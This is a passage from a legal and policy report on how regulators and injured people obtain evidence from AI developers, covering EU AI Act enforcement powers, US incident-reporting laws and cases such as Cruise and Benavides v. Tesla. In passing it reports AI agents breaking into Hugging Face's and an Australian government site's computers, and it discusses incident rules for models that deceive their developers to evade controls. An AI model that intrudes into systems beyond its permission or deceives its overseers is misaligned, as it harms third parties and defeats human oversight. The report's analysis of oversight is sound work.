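| Interim suspension | Commission, in urgent cases | Through a court | Through a court | Mainly through a court | Through a court |
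| Penalties for false answers | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Criminal | Vary by state | Criminal | Criminal |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) mainly enforce competition and consumer law, the UK's Information Commissioner enforces data-protection law, and Ofcom regulates online services. Each can investigate an AI developer only when the case involves its own field. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with developers and can't compel them. The government's update on AI in September 2026 listed no bill that would change this.

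### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that lacks some facts may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

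The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. If the pharmacy assistant counted as a high-risk system, its engineers could put the parent's question to version 3.2 repeatedly, but they could not overwrite that version with a retrained one to see whether the fault disappeared.

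This protection is fairly weak. The provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't need their permission. The rule also mentions only investigations, so a provider could argue that it doesn't cover an emergency repair.

Article 74 gives national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require. The European Commission's *Article 74* page lists two conditions that must both be met before they can obtain source code: the authority needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and tests or audits based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

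These conditions protect trade secrets, but they can also waste time. In the pharmacy case, one line of code searched for "mg" and missed "milligrams". An authority might spend weeks testing before it could ask to read that line.

Neither article will have much effect until the postponed high-risk rules start to apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

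Under Article 91, the Commission can request the technical documentation that the Act requires, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The European Commission's *Article 91* page adds that a company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for what they write.

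Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the information it has received is insufficient to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models). The Office must first consult the board of national representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page.

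Article 93 covers the measures that the Commission can request from a provider. Article 94 gives providers procedural rights from EU product law, including the right to be heard before the Commission acts, except in urgent cases.

None of these articles lets the Commission summon an employee or enter an office. The law firm Orrick (2024) noted that the Commission's powers over large online platforms differ in this respect, and the amendments of July 2026 did not add such powers to Articles 91 to 93. The AI Office has wider powers, including site inspections, over an AI system that a developer has built on its own model. It might therefore be able to inspect a company's offices when investigating its chatbot, but not when investigating an unreleased research model. To find out why a test of such a model continued after a warning, it would have to send written questions, and the company would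 decide who drafted the answers.

The Commission has set out the details of model access in separate procedural rules. It invited comments on a draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to the law firm CMS (2026). The final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), followed on 20 July and entered into force on 10 August. It gives providers at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the minimum in the draft was 14 days.

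The Commission can require access to the model's parameters, its source code and the computers that run it, and may inspect and change the system's state during a test. It may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also set a minimum speed, so that a developer can't meet the requirement with a connection too slow for thousands of tests.

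The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would track the evaluators, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This keeps the test questions from the developer. But if somebody later leaks the parameters, the missing logs will make it harder to tell whether an evaluator did it. An independent body could keep encrypted logs and open them only after a suspected leak.

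When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider any contracts they had with the developer or any other provider during at least the previous 12 months. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would have to explain those ties. The rules do not automatically exclude experts with such ties, which is sensible because few others have worked with frontier models.

If the Commission decides to seek a fine, it sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider can answer in up to 50 pages, plus annexes, and see the documents the findings mention, with business secrets removed. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file, including other companies' secrets, if they promise not to pass them on. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each information request restarts the five years, but the total can't usually exceed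 ten.

### Whether the Commission can restrict a model

Commentators disagree about whether the AI Office can restrict models from the European market. On 7 September 2026, MLex (2026) quoted Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, as saying that the office cannot do so and that its strongest sanction is a fine. Five weeks earlier, in the same publication, Borak (2026) had reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the office can restrict them. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, also writes that restriction, withdrawal and recall are available in extreme cases.

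Article 93 supports Borak and Christoph. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission "may request providers to" restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. Providers can be fined for failing to comply with a requested measure, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. Recital 164, in the copy published by Springlex (2024), also lists requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model among the ways to enforce the Act.

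If a developer refuses, the Commission would have to fine it, as Scannell says, because Article 93 does not let officials switch off a model themselves. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which may be less than it expects to earn from the model. Article 101 sets the same maximum for all these infringements, including withholding information or access, for which Christoph wrongly gives 1 per cent.

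The July procedural rules go further than Article 93. In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, based on a preliminary finding of an infringement and before it opens formal proceedings. A developer might challenge such an order in court, because Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures and implementing rules are not allowed to add essential powers to an act. Scannell also notes that a ban might achieve little if people could still reach the model over the internet. If anyone can download a model's parameters, a recall would not affect the copies already made.

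### The information requests of August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and how they train their models. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes these requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

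Asking so many companies at once lets the European Commission compare their answers. If 25 developers can say how they cut their test computers off from the internet and five can't, it knows to question those five next. But written answers only describe what a company says it does, and the Commission would need an evaluation to check them. It calls informal technical dialogues with developers a "first tool of choice", so it may be some time before it runs an evaluation.

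The requests followed incidents that may fall outside the Act. The Act does not apply to the research, testing and development of models before they reach the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had not released the main model that broke into Hugging Face. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty.

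The Commission has a reasonable argument in the Hugging Face case, because the agents acted on a real company's computers, whatever OpenAI intended. That argument is weaker for a dangerous model that stays inside its test environment. An inspector would want to see such a model before it escapes, so legislators should state clearly that the AI Office can examine it.

### The United States

Congress has given no federal agency general authority over frontier models, so the FTC uses powers from older law. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to file special reports without suspecting them of breaking the law. In September 2025, it used this power to ask seven companies how their chatbots affect children. In an investigation of unfair or deceptive practices, it can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers and testimony under oath. If a company refuses,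 the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. The FTC normally keeps investigations confidential, so outsiders may learn little unless it brings a case. It can easily investigate whether a company's public claims about safety were true, but it may have a weaker legal basis for treating a flaw in an unreleased model as an unfair practice towards customers.

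State attorneys general can also act under consumer-protection law. In August, 15 of them wrote to OpenAI asking for more details of the Hugging Face incident. On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. OpenAI was not legally required to answer the letter, but a court can enforce the subpoena.

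New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a specialist AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit on 17 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit will lead enforcement of the state's RAISE Act, which covers frontier developers, provide technical expertise to other investigations in her office, and work on privacy and fraud. Her office has also invited employees in the AI industry to report wrongdoing. Their tips could help investigators write much better subpoenas by showing them which test reports to demand.

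California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, already requires incident reports.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Applies from 2 December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU Code of Practice, most capable general-purpose models | 15 days; 10 after a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | Voluntary code for meeting a duty in force |
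| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US federal, FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Bill |

The definition of an incident can matter more than the deadline. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death, bodily injury or harm on the law's catastrophic scale. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore argue that it need not report agents that break into another company's servers but injure nobody. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and this gap would leave out some of the most useful evidence.

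SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The FRONTIER Act would set federal rules instead. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report critical safety incidents. These would include unauthorised access to a model's parameters, a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception, and loss of control, whether or not anyone was harmed. Larger developers would also need annual audits.

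The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

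But the Secretary would have to make that finding without any new power to investigate. The bill does not authorize subpoenas or demands for documents, and an incident report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The bill would also replace the state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, including those in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could lose useful requirements on developers and get in return a federal office with no power to check the reports it receives.

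Congress had not passed the bill by late November. If it does not pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Two failures to disclose

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about six metres.

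Cruise told the authorities about the crash the next day but left out the dragging. Its staff tried to show officials a video of the whole event but had trouble with the internet connection, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said it had seen only the part up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed. Cruise's written reports to the federal road-safety agency, one filed the next day and another ten days later, did not mention the dragging either.

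The motor vehicles department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then paid $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal agency and $500,000 in a criminal case, in which it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The suspension harmed Cruise far more than these payments, which came to about $2.1 million. The company stopped all its driverless taxis, its chief executive resigned within weeks, and General Motors ended its funding for the taxis in December 2024.

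In a review commissioned by Cruise, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees had set out to mislead officials, and instead blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators. The written reports made clear what Cruise had omitted, but Cruise and the officials still disagreed about what the officials had seen in a meeting. A regulator should therefore demand both a written account and its own copy of the original recording.

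In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent got into a government health website that included a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days later, and the Australian government called the disclosure inadequate. OpenAI may have known about the incident for only part of that time. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would not make the developer discover it sooner.

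On 10 November 2026, the government published the 18 recommendations of a Rapid Review of the incident, led by the prime minister's department. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the review recommended considering compulsory reports, with deadlines, on misaligned behaviour and on cyber incidents involving agents. It also recommended exploring legal protection for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, and considering changes to criminal law for serious misconduct. The government accepted the recommendations and said work on them had begun.

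The government also announced a new regulator for frontier developers that want to operate in Australia, with the Australian AI Safety Institute providing technical expertise. Developers would have to keep their systems secure, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluations and report incidents rapidly. The government has not published a draft law, a start date, a size threshold or a deadline for reporting incidents.

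It also has to decide how far it can use a company's report against that company. Australia already restricts such use for some information about cyber incidents. In October, a parliamentary committee recommended expanding these protections for AI developers, but the announcement did not mention them.

### The case for standing supervision

All these powers work better if the regulator already knows the company. Bank supervisors inspect a bank's books regularly, without waiting for it to fail. Wills proposes the same approach for AI in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. Developers could not train a model above a certain size unless they submitted to supervision. Officials would regularly read internal documents, interview staff and attend meetings, and could respond with informal advice, changes to a product or a delayed launch.

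Such a supervisor might have changed what happened at OpenAI. An official who read the company's security alerts every month could have asked about the agents' message board after the warning of 27 June. An investigator who arrives afterwards has to learn who works where and which records exist before they can ask useful questions.

Wills acknowledges several dangers. Supervisors may become too deferential to companies that could later offer them much higher salaries. They may use their discretion arbitrarily, or delay useful products through excessive caution. Companies may also struggle to know how to comply. Requiring supervisors to give written reasons for each major decision, and letting companies appeal quickly to a court, would address much of the concern about arbitrariness. These measures would do little about deference, because companies rarely appeal against lenient decisions.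 Rotating supervisors between developers every few years would help reduce deference.

Developers also have legal and practical objections to handing over so much:

- **Trade secrets.** Officials already hold drug formulas and designs for nuclear plants, and the safeguards that protect a developer's secrets during an audit would work for them too.
- **Self-incrimination.** In the EU's competition cases, a company must hand over existing documents and answer factual questions, but officials can't force it to admit an infringement. In the United States, individuals may refuse to give testimony that could incriminate them, but companies have no such right. An engineer could therefore stay silent while the employer hands over the engineer's emails.
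- **Legal privilege.** Orrick explains that the Commission can't collect a company's correspondence with outside lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area. American law usually protects advice from in-house lawyers too. A company could ask its lawyers to run the whole incident investigation, so that their report stays confidential. Privilege does not protect the underlying logs, and the regulator should demand those first.
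- **Compelled speech.** The US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked a Californian rule that made online businesses assess the risks of their content to children, although those reports went to the state and not to the public. A duty to report that an agent entered a server at 3 a.m. should be safer than a duty to give an opinion on a disputed risk, because it asks for a plain fact.

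Regulators have more difficulty getting evidence from foreign developers. The EU requires most providers based elsewhere to appoint a representative in the EU, and a company that wants European customers has good reason to cooperate. But an agent can break into a computer in a country where its developer sells nothing. Australia's proposed rules cover developers that wish to operate there, so they might not apply to such a company. Its home regulator would have to demand the evidence and share it, which requires an agreement between the two governments before the incident.

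A supervisor that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for spies. It can reduce this risk by reading files on the developers' computers and keeping only its notes. It then depends on the developers' systems, so it should also keep hashes of the files it has read to detect later changes.

The shortage of staff may be the hardest problem. Before the AI Office's powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, little more than one for each company that received questions in August. Christoph cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Governments could pay for these staff with a levy on the largest developers, just as the European Central Bank charges the banks it supervises. Unlike a private auditor's clients, the developers could not choose who audited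 them or decide whether to hire them again.

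## Obtaining and using evidence in liability claims

A regulator can fine a developer, but a person injured by an AI system usually has to sue for compensation. That person starts with far less evidence than the company. In the pharmacy case, the family may have a screenshot of the assistant's answer and a hospital record, while the provider has the logs, the training records and the waiver that postponed the tests on children's medicines.

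### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused their injury. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) summarises the state's general rule that everyone is responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. In a product liability claim, the claimant must instead show that a defect in the product caused the injury, and the manufacturer can be liable even if it was careful. When the alleged defect is in the design, courts in many US states still consider the manufacturer's choices, because they ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

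| Point to prove | Negligence | Product liability | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach or defect | The company took too little care | The product was less safe than people may expect, or its design was unreasonably dangerous | Test reports, approvals and waivers; the exact version and its failure rate |
| Causation | The carelessness led to the injury | The defect led to the injury | Conversation logs, repeated runs of the same version, medical records |
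| Foreseeability | The company should have expected this kind of harm | The company should have expected people to use the product this way | Complaints, earlier incidents, objections from staff |
| Responsibility | This company owed the claimant a duty of care | This company made, imported or substantially changed the product | Contracts, version histories, release records |

The family's best evidence of carelessness is that the release records contain no approval for opening the assistant to the public. The waiver helps show that the harm was foreseeable, because it establishes that the provider knew it had not tested questions about children. Neither the records nor the waiver proves that the assistant caused the overdose.

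US law is also unsettled on whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the company behind Character.AI go ahead where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

### From a higher risk to one injury

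Suppose researchers find that 2 per cent of children accidentally get too much painkiller when their parents rely on the leaflet in the box, and 3 per cent when their parents use the assistant. Of 1,000 children in the second group, 30 get too much. About 20 of them would have got too much anyway, so the assistant accounts for ten of the 30, or one third. In general, if *p*₀ is the rate of harm without the system and *p*₁ the rate with it, the share of harms attributable to the system is (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁.

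A claimant with no other evidence would fail the "more likely than not" test, because the chance that the assistant caused this overdose is only 33 per cent. If the rate with the assistant were 5 per cent, the chance would be 3/5, or 60 per cent, and the claimant could win. The chance exceeds 50 per cent when the system more than doubles the risk. In 1995, a US appeals court applied this threshold in *Daubert*, a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. English judges have been more reluctant to decide a case on such statistics alone.

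The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The two groups are alike.** If parents turn to the assistant when a child is very ill and they are tired, some of the extra overdoses may be due to the tiredness.
- **The system prevents no harm.** The assistant might prevent ten of the 20 overdoses that would have happened anyway and cause 20 new ones. The total would still be 30, but the assistant would have caused two thirds of them.
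- **The claimant is typical.** The risk may be much higher for parents who give a child's weight in pounds.
- **The rates are accurate.** If researchers found 20 overdoses among 1,000 children in one group and 50 among 1,000 in the other, the best estimate of the share would be 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval would run from about 33 to 76 per cent.

Logs can replace this average with evidence about an individual family. In the example of 30 overdoses at the 3 per cent rate, suppose the logs show that the assistant recommended too much in all ten cases it caused. They also show a wrong dose in one of the other 20, where the parent misread the measuring spoon and would have given too much whatever the assistant recommended. If a family's log contains a wrong dose, there is a 10 in 11 chance, or 91 per cent, that the assistant caused the overdose. A family whose log contains the correct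 dose has almost no case. The logs therefore help the families the assistant harmed and protect the provider from 19 weak claims.

A log can't show what the parent did after reading the answer, or whether she would have asked a pharmacist if the assistant had declined to reply. The court needs her testimony, the bottle and the hospital's blood test to determine that.

### The EU's new product liability rules

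The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. Article 4 lists software as a product. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which left out products launched on 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.

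A directive binds governments, which must pass national laws to implement it. All member states had to do so by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet, for example, approved a bill in December 2025. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Claimants therefore need to check the law of the country where they sue before relying on the articles below.

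Which rules apply also depends on the release date. A model launched in November 2026 stays under the old rules, but a later update that substantially modifies it may bring it under the new ones. A provider that updates its model every week will need good version records to show which rules apply.

**Disclosure.** Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets. They can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an "easily accessible and easily understandable manner", which would help a family that received a million lines of logs. The defendant can also ask for the claimant's evidence, such as the parent's other conversations about the illness. The family must sue before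 it can use this right, unless national law allows earlier disclosure.

**Presumptions.** The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but Article 10 makes this easier. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
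- An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. An overdose is typical of an assistant that recommends adult doses for children. If the defect or the causal link is excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure, particularly because the technology is complex, the claimant need only show that it is likely, and the court will presume it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a log in which the assistant gave the correct dose.

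The duty in Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that deleted the conversation under its normal schedule before anyone complained could argue that it did not breach the duty. The family might reply that a high-risk system without the logs required by the AI Act breaks a mandatory safety rule. But the company could answer that the logging rules aren't meant to prevent overdoses, and they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

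The software company that built the assistant can be liable as its manufacturer. So can the pharmacy chain if it puts its own name on the assistant. The developer of the general-purpose model may be liable as the maker of a defective component, unless it proves that the defect came from the assistant's design or from the software company's instructions. If several companies are liable, the family can usually recover the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. A company can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability.

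A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If it can still update the product, the relevant time extends for as long as it keeps control, so a company that learns of a fault after launch can't rely on its ignorance at launch. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

A chatbot's provider could argue that its assistant only supplied bad information, and rely on a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because its health column gave harmful advice. The better view is that a dangerous answer is a fault in how the software works, because its function is to produce answers. No EU court has settled the point under the new directive.

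Claimants have three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to sue normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. These periods are much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

Under the new directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss or corruption of private data. It doesn't cover a job applicant whom a program rejected because of her ethnicity, or a small business that lost customers because a program gave a false answer.

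The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people bring such claims under national law. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes it as setting common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume a causal link between a company's fault and what its system did.

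In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules were enough. Axel Voss, the German politician who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake and blamed lobbying by technology companies.

Other laws fill part of the gap. The customer whose details the office agent leaked can claim under EU data-protection law, where the company has to prove that it was not responsible. The rejected job applicant is worse off. EU discrimination law moves the burden of proof to the employer once she has shown facts that suggest discrimination, but the Court of Justice held in 2012 that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired instead, so she may never obtain those facts. The withdrawn directive would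 have helped her to get them, although she would usually still have had to prove that the employer or the provider was at fault.

### Discovery in the United States

Claimants in the United States have much stronger powers to obtain evidence. In federal court, each side can demand material relevant to a claim or defence, proportionate to the case and not privileged. The claimant can request documents, question employees under oath and subpoena other companies, such as the cloud provider. The family would do better to ask for the model version, system prompt and filter rules in use on 14 March, every test of that version, and every complaint about doses in the previous year. A request for "all safety documents" is likely to cause months of argument.

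Developers will object that source code and model parameters are trade secrets. Judges usually respond with a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. For source code, a typical order lets named experts read it in a locked room, on a computer with no internet connection, and print a limited number of pages. That is enough for an expert looking for the line that searched for "mg", but an expert who needs to run a model 1,000 times also needs computing power and a way to save the results, and the order should provide both.

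Experts should keep copies of their work where the defendant can't delete them. In November 2024, lawyers for the New York Times, which was suing OpenAI, told the court that the newspaper's experts had stored search results from their inspection of training data on one of OpenAI's machines, and that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased them. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not its original organisation, and blamed the loss on a change the newspaper had requested.

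Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party had a duty to preserve electronic evidence, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and lost evidence that cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as making the party pay for an expert to reconstruct the data. The harshest penalties, which include telling the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable and deciding the case against the party, require proof that the party *intended* to deprive the other side of the evidence. If the company with the office agent receives the customer's complaint and carelessly forgets to switch off its 30-day deletion, the jury could not presume from this alone that the logs were unfavourable to the company.

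State courts have their own rules on such penalties. According to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*, the family of a 19-year-old woman who died in a Tesla asked a Florida state court for a penalty that would end the case, alleging that the company had repeatedly refused to hand over records of impact tests.

### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the Tesla went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and injured Dillon Angulo.

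Angulo and the family of Benavides needed the car's data to show what Autopilot had detected before the crash. Electrek (2025), in a report strongly critical of Tesla, says the claimants' forensic expert found that within about three minutes of the crash, the car had packed its sensor video and other readings into one file, sent the file to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy. Tesla had told the claimants that this data did not exist. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a self-described hacker working for the claimants found the data on a chip from the car. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers all along.

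These facts show that Tesla's answer was wrong, but they don't establish whether it hid the file or searched badly. The claimants could prove that the file had existed and where it went because the car's memory contained traces of the upload. A claimant suing over an online chatbot has no such memory chip to examine, and so should ask for both the files and the records that list them, including upload receipts, storage inventories and deletion logs.

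In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the awards against Tesla as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

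The verdict is not final, because Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Business groups including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce support the appeal (*U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*). In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times the $42.6 million in compensation awarded against Tesla would be about $128 million. In September, Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, reported the claimants' reply that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash. In November, Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*,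 reported Tesla's argument that the driver's recklessness was the only cause.

### Chat logs and safety records in Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They had found his long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him, and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk before he used it. It also gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

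Both sides' numbers could be correct. A court needs the whole transcript to see whether the chatbot's advice to seek help came before, after or alongside the messages the parents quote.

The parents need internal records to show how much care OpenAI took, because the conversations can't show that. They allege that the company cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model their son used, and they later alleged that it had also loosened the model's rules on conversations about suicide. OpenAI acknowledged publicly in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Dated test reports could establish whether it knew this before Adam died in April, which matters for foreseeability. Causation is harder to prove, because no log can establish what he would have done without the chatbot.

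### Privilege and internal investigations

A company that has its lawyers run an internal investigation can often withhold their report from a claimant, but not the underlying logs. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects what employees tell the company's lawyers so that the lawyers can give legal advice, and a related rule protects documents that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. The claimant can still ask an engineer under oath when she first saw an alert, even if the engineer has already told the company's lawyers.

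Hiring an expert through a law firm doesn't always protect the expert's report from disclosure. After a hacker stole data from the bank Capital One in 2019, its lawyers asked the security company Mandiant to investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report in 2020. Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for such work, and the judge concluded that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

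A company can reduce this risk by running two separate inquiries. One team finds the cause and plans the repair, accepting that a court may read its report, while the lawyers assess the company's liability. Separating the inquiries is also better for safety, because engineers need to circulate the report on the cause widely. Under a federal rule of evidence, a claimant can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent or the product defective, so the company has one less reason to delay the repair.

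Legal advice can lose its privilege when a company shares it with an auditor, which helps explain why Anthropic withholds privileged material from METR. The auditor should at least ask how many documents the company has withheld as privileged and what they concern. Otherwise, a company could hide unfavorable test results by sending them to its lawyers and describing them as legal advice.

### Whether it pays to keep fewer records

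The claimant normally has to prove the case, so missing records can help a careless company. In the earlier example of the children's overdoses, suppose a court would accept the statistics as evidence of causation.

| Rate of overdoses with the assistant | Overdoses among 1,000 children | Caused by the assistant | Claims that succeed with logs | Claims that succeed without logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
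| 3% | 30 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 31 | 50 |

At 3 per cent, a provider without logs pays nobody, because there is only a one-in-three chance that its product harmed any given family. At 5 per cent, it pays everyone, including 20 families its product did not harm. Keeping no logs therefore saves money for a provider whose product adds a moderate risk, as long as it has no duty to keep them. In practice, it may also save money at 5 per cent, since families might be unable to measure the rate without the provider's data.

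A company still has several reasons to keep records. Without logs, it may be unable to rebut a presumption under the EU directive, show that its supplier caused the fault, or correct the fault. Missing files can also anger a jury. But these reasons may not persuade a company that expects few lawsuits. It would be more reliable for legislators to require logs and let courts presume that a missing required log would have supported the claimant. The presumption should apply whether the log was lost carelessly or deliberately, because only the company can prevent either kind of loss.

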